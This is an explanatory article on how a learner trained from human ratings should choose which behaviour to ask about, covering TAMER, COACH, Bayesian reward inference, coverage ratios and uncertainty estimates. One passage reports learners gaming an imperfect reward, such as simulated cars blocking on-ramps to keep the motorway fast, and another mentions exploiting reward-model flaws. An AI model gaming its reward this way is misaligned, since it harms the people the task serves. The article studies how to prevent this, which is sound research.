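# Choosing which learner behaviour a human teacher should rate

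## What does a rating tell the learner, and why must ratings be rationed?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person watches a computer system act and marks some of its behaviour as good or bad, and the system changes its behaviour to earn better marks. People use such methods when they can recognise good work but cannot write down a rule for it. For example, nobody had a formula for a good backflip, but in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do one with about an hour of human time. They used a closely related method, in which people say which of two short video clips looks better.

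The system in training is the *learner*, and the person who judges it is the *teacher*. A *rating* is one judgement of one piece of behaviour, given as a number or simply as good or bad. Learners often practise in simulation for hundreds or thousands of hours, and no teacher can watch all of that, so someone has to decide which pieces of behaviour the teacher will see. Each piece shown to the teacher is a *query*, and the number of ratings the teacher can give is the *budget*. Choosing queries well is a problem in active learning. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) defines active learning broadly as any situation where a system looks for its data instead of waiting to receive it.

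### States, actions and return

Picture a robot vacuum cleaner in a hallway with enough battery for two moves. Its *state* is whatever matters about its situation, here its position and the dust lying around. Its *actions* are the moves open to it. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number for how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$, and grams of dust collected will do for now. The *return* adds up the rewards over time and counts later ones for less:

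$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Researchers call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process.

A corridor with 4 grams of dust is to the left of the hallway, and a kitchen with 10 grams is beyond it. A study with 10 grams is to the right, and a spotless landing is beyond it. These numbers come from a five-state example in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021). With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left is worth $4 + 0.9 \times 10 = 13$ and going right is worth 10. Going right is better if $\gamma$ is below 0.6.

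We need two more quantities. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi$ over the actions the policy would choose. In our setting, however, the cleaner receives only the teacher's ratings, not a reward, and it has to work out what those ratings measure.

### TAMER: predict the rating, then chase it

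Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave one of the simplest answers. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), treats ratings as labels in an ordinary prediction problem. The teacher watches and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The learner keeps a model $\hat H(s,a)$ of the rating it would get for each action in each state. When a rating $h$ arrives, the learner computes the error $h - \hat H(s,a)$ and adjusts the model's weights to shrink it. This is supervised learning, the same technique that fits a model to labelled photographs. The learner then takes the action with the highest predicted rating:

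$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a').$$

TAMER does no planning, on the assumption that the teacher has already considered the consequences. It learns nothing when the teacher gives no rating, since the teacher may have looked away or left satisfied. Because people need at least a fifth of a second to react, in fast tasks TAMER spreads each rating over the last several actions, according to how likely the teacher was to have meant each one.

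Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game their learners were clearing about 66 lines per game. In Knox and Stone's own tests, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. The best automatic methods of the day cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

The drawback of always taking the top-rated action is that the teacher sees and rates only what the learner currently prefers. Knox and Stone found this approach sufficient in their tasks, because an action that keeps drawing disapproval soon drops below some alternative. They added that it would not be sufficient where the teacher is unaware of some actions or does not know their value.

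### Three readings of the same number

TAMER works if the teacher's rating reflects the long-run value of an action. A teacher could mean something else. She might be scoring only what just happened, which makes the rating an immediate reward. Or she might be scoring improvement over what the learner usually does. The technical name for that last quantity is the *advantage*:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

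MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed the advantage reading after finding that people's ratings shift with the learner's current behaviour. Here is what three perfectly consistent teachers, all wanting the same clean house, would say to the vacuum cleaner in the hallway:

| What the rating measures | Going left | Going right |
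|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 4 | 10 |
| Long-run value | 13 | 10 |
| Improvement, if the cleaner usually goes right | +3 | 0 |
| Improvement, if the cleaner usually goes left | 0 | −3 |

Given the first row, TAMER turns right every time and collects 10 when it could have collected 13. The teacher made no mistake, and more ratings would not help. Shah and colleagues saw the same failure in a simulated grid world where a program acted as the teacher. TAMER did badly when the ratings were immediate rewards, while Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adds up future rewards itself, handled them.

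The opposite error is just as easy to make. Suppose the teacher says "good" (+1) at each of three steps towards a dirty room and says nothing when the cleaner backs away. A learner that treats praise as reward and maximises the discounted total does best by walking to the room, then backing out and re-entering for ever, since the teacher praises each re-entry. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the total is about 6.2, compared with 2.7 for walking to the room and stopping. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which learners fell into this kind of reward cycle.

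A learner that treats praise for improvement as a fixed score can abandon the action being praised. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to train a small wheeled robot running TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. The robot then drove forward, because the single reward was weaker than the earlier burst and lowered the predicted rating for staying below the one for moving. Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats a rating as an advantage and uses it to raise or lower the probability of an action, so any praise strengthens the action. The demonstration, with one of the researchers as trainer, shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

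The immediate-reward reading has the least support as a description of real teachers. Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people do not typically rate that way, and a review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presents the central theoretical contribution of this line of work as the point that human feedback is not a Markov-decision-process reward. It is less clear which of the other two readings fits better.

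### From ratings to an inferred goal

TAMER keeps a single best guess about the teacher. To choose queries sensibly, a learner also needs some idea of what it does not know, and the usual tool for that is Bayesian inference. The learner starts with a *prior*, a probability $P(r)$ for each reward function the teacher might have in mind. After queries $q_1,\dots,q_n$ with ratings $y_1,\dots,y_n$, which together make up the data $D$, its belief is

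$$P(r \mid D) \;\propto\; P(r)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid q_i, r).$$

Each factor in the product is the probability that a teacher with goal $r$ would give that rating to that behaviour. The result is the learner's *inferred goal*, and the *reward model* is the function that predicts ratings from it.

Suppose the cleaner thinks the teacher is equally likely to want as much dust gone as possible or to want quiet. It makes a noisy pass through the kitchen, and the teacher rates this "good". A teacher who wants the dust gone would give that rating with probability 0.9, and one who wants quiet would give it with probability 0.3, so the probability of the dust goal rises from 0.5 to $0.45/(0.45+0.15) = 0.75$. Next the cleaner asks for a rating of returning to its charging dock, which either teacher would call good with probability 0.8. The probability of the dust goal stays at 0.75 because the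 rating doesn't help distinguish the two goals, and avoiding such uninformative queries is most of the reason to choose them carefully.

The three readings of a rating give different forms to the factor $P(y_i \mid q_i, r)$. Suppose the teacher gives a 4 for entering the corridor. If the learner treats the 4 as immediate reward, it learns nothing about what the kitchen is worth. If it treats the 4 as long-run value, the rating covers the corridor and the kitchen together, and the learner concludes that the kitchen contains little worth fetching.

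For ratings in classes such as "bad", "ok" and "good", White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a concrete version. They rescale the predicted return of a clip $\sigma$ to a number $\tilde R$ between 0 and 1 and divide that range into classes, with boundaries $\bar R_0 = 0, \bar R_1, \dots, \bar R_n = 1$. The probability that the teacher picks class $i$ is then

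$$P(i \mid \sigma) \;\propto\; e^{-k(\tilde R-\bar R_i)(\tilde R-\bar R_{i+1})}.$$

The score for a class peaks when the clip's return falls in the middle of that class, and $k$ sets how reliable the teacher is assumed to be. With two classes split at 0.5 and $k=10$, a clip with a return of 0.7 is rated "good" with probability 0.88. White and colleagues set the boundaries so that the share of clips in each class matches the share the teacher gave that rating, which allows for strict and lenient teachers.

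### Ratings against comparisons

Much of the research on choosing queries does not use ratings at all. It uses pairwise comparisons, where the teacher sees two clips and picks the better one. The standard model, due to Bradley and Terry, is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)}+e^{R(\sigma_2)}},$$

where $R$ is the total reward over a clip. Add 5 to both scores and nothing changes. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note, comparisons can therefore reveal only differences in reward. White and colleagues make the practical point: a teacher who compares two dreadful clips has no way to report that both are bad. A comparison also carries at most one bit of information, where a five-class rating can carry up to 2.3.

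Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a stronger result for language models. No algorithm given only which response won can always identify the model its developer would prefer. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, worth 100, while its rival wins on two other prompts by 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the rival two to one. They propose asking annotators how much they would pay for the better response, which still compares two responses but also measures how much better one is.

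Comparisons took over from ratings partly because Christiano and colleagues found them easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning. Researchers also worried, with some reason, that numerical ratings would be noisy and badly calibrated. In an eight-person study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants frequently gave different ratings to behaviour with comparable returns, though learners trained on those ratings did only slightly worse than learners trained on simulated ones. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts a teacher's running ratings into comparisons between nearby moments because people's standards change over time.

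Comparisons are not always easier to give than ratings. White and colleagues had 20 people spend 30 minutes giving two-class ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons. They gave about 14 ratings a minute against 8.7 comparisons and found rating less demanding, and learners trained on their ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. However, two-class ratings don't show the learner which of two clips in the same class is better. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, found that other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across ten simulated tasks. But a program supplied all the feedback, and both ratings and comparisons were sensitive to added noise.

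The mathematics of query selection mostly carries over from comparisons to ratings, because both kinds of answer update the same belief about the goal. Measured reductions in the number of queries may not carry over, particularly those from a simulated teacher who is always equally reliable.

### The selection problem

A teacher has time to rate only a small share of what a learner does. In the human study by White and colleagues, half an hour at 14 ratings a minute came to about 420 ratings. Each covered a clip of 50 time steps, so the teacher judged some 21,000 of the 4 million steps the learner took, or about 0.5%. Christiano and colleagues likewise collected judgements on less than 1% of their learners' experience.

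So let $\mathcal{C}$ be the pool of behaviour the learner could ask about and $B$ the budget. The learner picks a set $S$ of $B$ queries, receives the ratings, fits a reward model $\hat r_S$, and adopts the policy $\hat\pi_S$ with the highest return under that model. Writing $G_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and $r^*$ for the teacher's true goal, the problem is

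$$\max_{S \subseteq \mathcal{C},\; |S| = B} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, G_{r^*}(\hat\pi_S) \,\big], \qquad \hat\pi_S = \arg\max_\pi G_{\hat r_S}(\pi).$$

The learner does not know $r^*$, so the expectation runs over the goals it still thinks possible and over the ratings each would produce.

The goal is a policy that serves the teacher well, and an accurate reward model matters only as far as it helps with that. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it does not know. The robot can see four items but can take only four steps, and only two routes could turn out to be best. Both routes pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs ratings of only the apple and the corn to choose between them. That takes two queries instead of four.

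Solving the problem exactly is infeasible at any realistic size. There are more than $10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 queries from a pool of 1,000, and for every choice the learner would have to consider each possible set of answers and work out the resulting policy. Practical methods instead use an *acquisition function*, which scores possible queries, and the learner asks the one with the highest score. The formula above also leaves out differences in cost between queries, which Lopes and Montesano's general version includes as a separate term.

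The source of the pool $\mathcal{C}$ limits which behaviour the learner can query. Sometimes the pool is fixed. Metz and colleagues recorded clips from learners at many stages of training before fitting any reward model. A learner with such a pool can still use each answer to choose its next query, but it can never query behaviour that nobody recorded. Clips can also be collected during learning. In the system Christiano and colleagues built, the policy acts, people judge clips of its recent behaviour, the reward model updates, and the policy adapts to the new model, all simultaneously. They found that collecting judgements during training improved results and kept the learner from exploiting flaws in its reward model. But the pool is then limited to what the current policy produces, and every answer changes the pool for the next query.

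## Why do ratings of a learner's own behaviour leave other behaviour unjudged?

Suppose the vacuum cleaner always turns right out of the hallway, so the teacher rates only what it does in the study and on the landing. After a thousand ratings, its reward model may predict her ratings for the study almost perfectly. It will have learned nothing about the kitchen, because the likelihood used to fit the model includes only the behaviour she rated.

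At each step the learner picks an action, the world responds, and the teacher gives a rating $y_t$. If her goal were $r$, the probability of the whole record $D$ would be

$$P(D \mid r) = \prod_t \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; P(y_t \mid s_t, a_t, r).$$

Only the last factor contains $r$. The policy $\pi_t$ may change as ratings come in, but it responds to the ratings themselves and not to the goal behind them, so it is the same for every candidate goal and cancels. If ratings measure immediate reward, the last factor depends only on $r(s_t,a_t)$, the reward for something the learner actually did. Now take two goals, $r_1$ and $r_2$, that agree wherever the learner has been and differ everywhere else. They give the record the same probability, so Bayes's rule leaves

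$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid D)}{P(r_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)}.$$

The kitchen might be the room that most needs cleaning under $r_1$ and out of bounds under $r_2$. However many times the teacher rates behaviour in the study, the odds of $r_1$ against $r_2$ stay the same as before the first rating.

Most other interpretations of a rating also leave other behaviour unjudged. If a rating measures long-run value $Q^\pi$, it sums the rewards that follow under the learner's own policy, so it covers only what happens where that policy goes. The exception is a teacher who rates each action against the best alternative she knows of. Her low rating for turning right would give some information about the kitchen.

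Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove in general that even if a learner knows the exact return of every path open to it from its starting point, the rewards of transitions it cannot reach could still be anything. A learner with ratings of only its own behaviour knows even less, because the rewards of places it could reach but doesn't are also free to vary. Skalse and colleagues add that such ambiguity is harmless if every goal that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. That would be true of the cleaner if the kitchen were locked, but the kitchen is open, so $r_1$ and $r_2$ lead to different behaviour.

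### From errors in ratings to errors in return

How much damage can a wrong reward model do? That depends on how often the policy visits the places where the model is wrong. The *visitation distribution* of a policy records this, counting later visits for less:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. As Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) set out in *Correlated Proxies*, a policy's return is its average reward under this distribution, up to a scaling factor. With return defined as a plain discounted sum, the factor is $1/(1-\gamma)$:

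$$G_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

Write this once for the reward model $\hat r$ and once for the true goal $r^*$, subtract, and take absolute values inside the sum. The result is

$$\big|G_{\hat r}(\pi) - G_{r^*}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big|\hat r(s,a) - r^*(s,a)\big|.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an average error of 0.02, the estimated return is off by at most 0.2. It is off by that much only if all the errors have the same sign, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel.

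The average here runs over the places that $\pi$ itself goes. Ratings of $\pi$ can make it small. But the learner fits a reward model in order to find a better policy $\pi'$, and the error for $\pi'$ is an average over different places. The *coverage ratio* measures how different:

$$C(\pi',\pi) = \max_{s,a}\, \frac{d^{\pi'}(s,a)}{d^{\pi}(s,a)}.$$

Since $\pi'$ never visits anything more than $C$ times as often as $\pi$ does, its average error is at most $C$ times that of $\pi$, and the bound on its return is also at most $C$ times as large.

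Suppose the cleaner's old policy spends 1% of its time at the top of the cellar stairs. The reward model is wrong there by 2, the full width of a scale from −1 to 1, and right everywhere else, so its average error is 0.02, which looks small. A new policy that spends 40% of its time at the stairs has a coverage ratio of 40. Under that policy, the reward model's average error rises to 0.8, and the error in the estimated return rises from 0.2 to 8. If the old policy never visited the stairs, the ratio is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error.

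The ratio also determines how many ratings a guarantee requires. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study a learner that sees only the total reward of each complete run. They prove that after $n$ runs, the error in a new policy's estimated return shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the ratio, provided the reward model can represent the true goal. A policy with a ratio of 40 therefore needs 40 times as many ratings as one with a ratio of 1 for the same guarantee.

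Jia and colleagues show that the step-by-step ratio between two policies is the relevant one even when people rate whole runs, though the analysis gains an extra factor that grows with the length of the run. This is more favourable than the obvious analysis suggests, which compares how often each policy produces each complete path. Suppose a run has 20 junctions in a row, and the old policy turns left or right at random while the new one always turns left. The ratio is 2 at any single junction, but $2^{20}$, about a million, for the complete path.

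A learner can't simply check this ratio before it starts. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that the ratio for the best policy depends on that policy, which the learner is still trying to find. Ratings that cover only the best policy may also not be enough. A reward model that is fitted once and never updated can steer the learner towards any policy the model overrates, so the guarantee from Jia and colleagues requires ratings that cover every policy the learner might adopt.

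A learner limited to a fixed set of data cannot improve poor coverage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof that when the ratio for the best policy is infinite, no algorithm can be guaranteed to do better than the policy that collected the data. A learner that is still acting can collect the data it lacks, but whether it does depends on how it chooses its actions.

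### Three routes to one door

A delivery robot can reach a customer by the street, through the park or through a tunnel. The teacher would rate the street 0.6, the park 0.9 and the tunnel −1, the same every time. The robot keeps one estimate for each route and replaces it with the teacher's rating after receiving one. It is *greedy*, meaning it always takes the route with the highest estimate. It happens to try the street first. The table lists its estimates for street, park and tunnel before each trip, and the route it then takes.

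| Trip | All estimates start at 0 | All estimates start at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0: street | 1, 1, 1: street |
| 2 | 0.6, 0, 0: street | 0.6, 1, 1: tunnel |
| 3 | 0.6, 0, 0: street | 0.6, 1, −1: park |
| 4 | 0.6, 0, 0: street | 0.6, 0.9, −1: park |

The robot whose estimates start at 0 keeps taking the street. Over a hundred trips it receives a hundred ratings of 0.6. It learns nothing from the last 99, and its estimate for the park is still 0.

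The robot that starts at 1 gets a lower rating than that for the street, so it tries another route. It has found the park by its third trip, and its ratings over a hundred trips total 87.8, compared with 60 for the other robot and 90 for one that took the park every time. But it had to enter the tunnel. Trying the park on the second trip would only have delayed this, because the tunnel's untested estimate of 1 is still higher than the park's 0.9. A starting estimate of 0.8 would have done better, because a robot with that estimate always finds the park and enters the tunnel only if it happens to try it before the park. But nobody can pick 0.8 without already having a fair idea of the ratings.

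The sum also counts the tunnel as one bad mark among a hundred. If the tunnel floods and destroys the robot, 27.8 extra points do little to make up for the loss, and it would be far better for the teacher to judge the tunnel without sending the robot in.

The teacher could get the first robot off the street by disapproving of its choice, as Knox and Stone expect a good trainer to do, but only if she knows about the park and rates the street lower because the park is better. A rating of −0.3 would push the street's score below 0, and the robot would try something else, though possibly the tunnel. If she simply reports that the street is fairly good, the robot stays there.

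In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out exactly when a greedy learner risks falling into this trap. They call the cause a *decoy*, which is a goal the learner considers possible, under which some inferior option keeps its true rating but would be the best option. For the robot, "street 0.6, park 0, tunnel 0" is a decoy, and every trip down the street confirms it.

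They prove that if a decoy exists, a greedy learner has some chance of staying on the inferior option forever, even if it begins with one noisy rating of every option. The chance may be very small, since the early ratings have to mislead the learner in a particular way. If there is no decoy, the greedy learner's total loss grows only with the logarithm of time. For example, if the robot knew in advance that the three ratings were 0.6, 0.9 and −1 but not which route had which, it could infer from a single 0.6 that a better route existed, and it would leave the street at once. Greedy choice succeeds in this case mainly because of the robot's prior knowledge.

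### Why low estimates last

The two robots began with opposite errors. One overestimated the tunnel, so it went there and discovered its mistake. The other had no reason to visit the park, which it underestimated, so its error was never corrected. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) described this asymmetry in people and organisations before there was research on learning from human ratings, and called it the "hot stove effect". Anyone who repeats what worked and drops what didn't will end up biased against options that at first looked worse than they are.

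With noisy ratings, the bias appears even if the starting estimates are fair. Suppose the teacher is distracted on the robot's first trip through the park and rates the trip 0.4. That is below the street's 0.6, so the robot never returns to the park. A mistakenly high rating of 1.0 for the street would be corrected, because the robot would take the street again and the next few ratings would bring the average down.

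The learner doesn't have to avoid an option completely for this to happen. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers one that merely samples less of what it likes less. It observes an option $k$ times, then $h$ more times if the first average was above the true value and $l$ more times if it was below. If the true value is 0 and the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected final average is

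$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}.$$

With $k=2$, $h=10$, $l=1$ and $\sigma=1$, this comes to −0.141, and about 59% of such learners finish with an average below zero. The learner uses the observations it has correctly, but it collects fewer after a bad start. A first average of +1 leads to ten more observations, which bring the expected final average down to 1/6. A first average of −1 leads to only one more, which brings the expected final average up to −2/3.

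A Bayesian learner, which gives small samples less weight, does better than one that uses plain averages. Denrell proves that its beliefs are right on average over many cases, but with normally distributed values and noise, most of them still end up too low, offset by a minority that are too high. The bias of plain averages fades if sampling continues, but it remains for a robot that has stopped visiting the park.

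In the formula, bias also increases with noise. Denrell and March likewise concluded that learning works particularly against risky and novel options. They found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but also makes the learner persist longer with options that really are bad.

When a learner tries behaviour whose reward it overestimates, the teacher's ratings can correct the estimate, but only while she is still rating. Once she stops, the learner is still drawn to overestimated behaviour, and no new rating corrects it. Experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how much harm this can do. They trained learners on an imperfect reward alone in five tasks where that reward tracked the true one reasonably well under an ordinary base policy. In a traffic simulation, the imperfect reward was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. The learner's cars blocked the motorway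 on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The true score fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to −57,000. It also fell below the base policy's score in the other four tasks. No human gave ratings in these experiments. Four of the imperfect rewards were hand-written, and in the fifth task, which used a language model, a larger reward model served as the true goal.

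They penalised the learner for going where the base policy rarely went. The penalty grows with the average of $d^{\pi'}/d^{\pi}$ over the new policy's own visits, so it is closely related to the coverage ratio. At its best setting, it kept the true score above the base policy's in all five tasks. It is a sensible safeguard once ratings have ended, but it won't lead a robot that has only ever taken the street to try the park, because the penalty on any other route is infinite.

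### When a reward model can judge places it has no ratings for

The robot with a separate number for each route is an extreme case, because rating one route doesn't change the numbers for the others. Most reward models use *features*, measurable properties that different pieces of behaviour share, so rating one piece of behaviour can change the predictions for another.

Suppose the robot describes each route by its tree cover and its darkness. The street scores 1 and 0, the park 1.5 and 0, and the tunnel 0 and 1. The reward model is a weighted sum, $\hat r = w_1 \times \text{trees} + w_2 \times \text{darkness}$. One rated trip down the street fixes $w_1 = 0.6$. The model then predicts $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$ for the park, which is exactly right even though the robot has never been there. The trip provides no information about $w_2$, because the street isn't dark, so the prediction for the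 tunnel doesn't change.

For such a model, coverage is a matter of features and not of places. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define it this way for comparisons between a language model's answers. They measure how much the features vary under each policy, and take the smallest $C$ for which the new policy's variation is at most $C$ times the old policy's in every direction. This number never exceeds the ordinary ratio between the policies and can be far smaller. (Comparisons do need at least two different routes, since comparing the street with itself reveals nothing about trees.)

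A greedy learner can still fail when ratings depend on features. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost every problem where the rating is a weighted sum of features and the situation never changes. If the situation varies enough between decisions, the decoys disappear, because even a greedy learner then meets enough combinations of features to work out all the weights. The weighted sum matters as much as the variety, since a model that assumes only that similar behaviour earns similar ratings has decoys in almost every case, whether or not the situation changes. With such a model, rating one street helps the learner predict the rating of the next street, but not that of a tunnel across town.

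The prediction for the park also depended on the rating rising in a straight line with tree cover. But the teacher might like some trees and find dense woodland gloomy. A line fitted to lightly planted streets would then be accurate for those streets and wrong for dense woodland, and rating more streets wouldn't fix it. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of weights lets it represent the true goal. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the problem gets worse as the policy changes. The weights that best fit the first policy's behaviour are no longer the best for the new policy, so training can end at the wrong policy even with unlimited data from the first.

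When ratings don't settle a prediction, it depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, meaning its algorithm's built-in tendency to favour some explanations over others. Skalse and colleagues note that if the learner moves somewhere with very different reachable states, the reward it has learned there depends mostly on this bias. In a large neural network, part of the bias comes from earlier training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human comparisons, starting from different language models. When the two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained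 their own reward models on identical data and found the same difference, which was hard to train away.

Extrapolation is safest close to the rated behaviour, and CueLearner, a robotics method, builds on this. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, have the teacher give directions such as "more to the left" instead of ratings. A model $\phi$ learns to predict the correction for an action from feedback on a base policy. The robot then applies it repeatedly:

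$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \phi(s, a_k).$$

Each correction moves the action further from those the teacher commented on, so the predictions become less reliable. Schiavi and colleagues therefore collect new feedback on the corrected actions and retrain, and they cap how far an action may move from the base policy's choice. If they need feedback on the full range of actions from the start, they let the base policy act at random.

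A test of this used a simulated four-legged robot, with a route-planning program as the teacher. Rotating the robot's distance sensor by 15° cut its success rate from 93% to 72%. With 500 pieces of feedback and a cap of 60° on each change of direction, the success rate recovered to 82%. The robot was then placed in a much harder building, with doorways and narrow corridors, where the original policy succeeded 68% of the time and collided 4% of the time.

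| Source of corrections | Cap of 60° | Cap of 180° |
|---|---|---|
| Learned feedback model | 65% success, 8% collisions | 61% success, 21% collisions |
| Route-planning program | 73% success, 3% collisions | 93% success, 3% collisions |

The program's results show that good navigation in this building needed changes of more than 60°. The cap ruled those out, but without the cap, the learned model made the robot crash five times as often as the policy it was meant to improve.

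## How can a learner find the behaviour it is most unsure how the teacher would rate?

The delivery robot that never left the street had an estimate of 0.6 for the street and 0 for the park. The first estimate was based on a hundred ratings and the second on none, but the robot kept no record of this difference. To choose queries by how much they would reveal, a learner needs both a predicted rating for each piece of behaviour and a measure of how far off that prediction might be.

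### Uncertainty from distance

A *Gaussian process* supplies both numbers by formula. It treats the ratings of any set of behaviours as jointly normally distributed, and assumes that similar behaviours get similar ratings. Take a robot that sums up each attempt to lift a box in one number $x$, the *outcome* of the attempt. A function called the kernel measures how similar two outcomes are:

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

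The length scale $\ell$ is roughly how far the outcome must move before the rating can change much. Suppose the teacher has rated $n$ outcomes, her ratings form the list $\mathbf{y}$, and the noise in each has variance $\sigma_n^2$. The predicted rating of a new outcome $x$ then has mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}_x^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad v(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_x^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_x.$$

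Here $K$ holds the similarities among the rated outcomes, $\mathbf{k}_x$ holds the similarities between those outcomes and $x$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the ratings so far. The variance is its value before any ratings, $k(x,x)$, minus the amount by which the ratings have reduced it. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, derives these standard formulas.

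With a single rating $y$ at outcome 0, a length scale of 1, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the matrices shrink to single numbers:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{k(x,0)\,y}{1.1}, \qquad v(x) = 1 - \frac{k(x,0)^2}{1.1}.$$

The table gives the results for a rating of 1, and then the variance after a second rating in one of two places.

| Outcome | Predicted rating | Variance after one rating at 0 | After a second rating at 0 | After a second rating at 3 instead |
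|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The robot learns almost nothing about outcome 3 from the first rating. Repeating the query at 0 barely helps, while asking at 3 removes most of the uncertainty there and reduces the uncertainty at outcome 1 as much as the repeat would. A learner that always asks where $v(x)$ is largest would ask at 3 next.

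The ratings $\mathbf{y}$ don't appear in the variance formula, so the robot would be just as certain after a rating of −5 as after a rating of 1. This lets a learner plan a whole batch of queries before hearing any answers. But a surprising answer doesn't make the learner more uncertain, unless the learner uses it to revise the length scale or the noise.

The variance depends heavily on those settings. If $\ell$ were 3 instead of 1, the single rating at 0 would cut the variance at outcome 3 to 0.67. If $\ell$ were 0.3, the variance at outcome 1 would still be 1.00. Rasmussen and Williams fit the same data with three length scales. With the correct length scale of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With a length scale of 0.3, the best-fitting noise is almost zero, so the model treats every wobble as a real change. With a length scale of 3, it rises to 0.89, so the model treats most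 of the wobbles as noise. Their data clearly favour the correct setting, but a learner with only two or three ratings may have little evidence for choosing one.

Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, used a Gaussian process to model a human expert's numerical ratings of a robot's grasps. Their variance formula adds the noise in the expert's ratings, so it would give 0.19 at outcome 0 and 1.10 at outcome 3 in the example above. The robot asks for a rating only if the square root of this variance, divided by the noise's standard deviation, exceeds a threshold. This ratio is 1.4 at outcome 0 and 3.3 at outcome 3. It can't fall below 1, and a value near 1 means that almost all the remaining uncertainty is noise in the expert's judgement. The robot also asks only about outcomes it has already produced, because it doesn't know which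 movements would produce any others.

### Uncertainty from disagreement

The standard calculation for a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of ratings, and it needs a sensible measure of similarity, which is hard to write down for video clips or paragraphs of text. Researchers who use neural networks as reward models usually train several of them, an *ensemble*, and see where they differ. If $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_M$ are the models and $\bar r$ is their average, the disagreement about a query $q$ is

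$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\hat r_m(q) - \bar r(q)\big)^2.$$

All the models learn from the same ratings, but each starts from different random weights, and often each sees the ratings in a different order or weighted differently. Training makes their predictions more similar for behaviour the teacher has rated, but these random differences can have more effect on their predictions for other behaviour.

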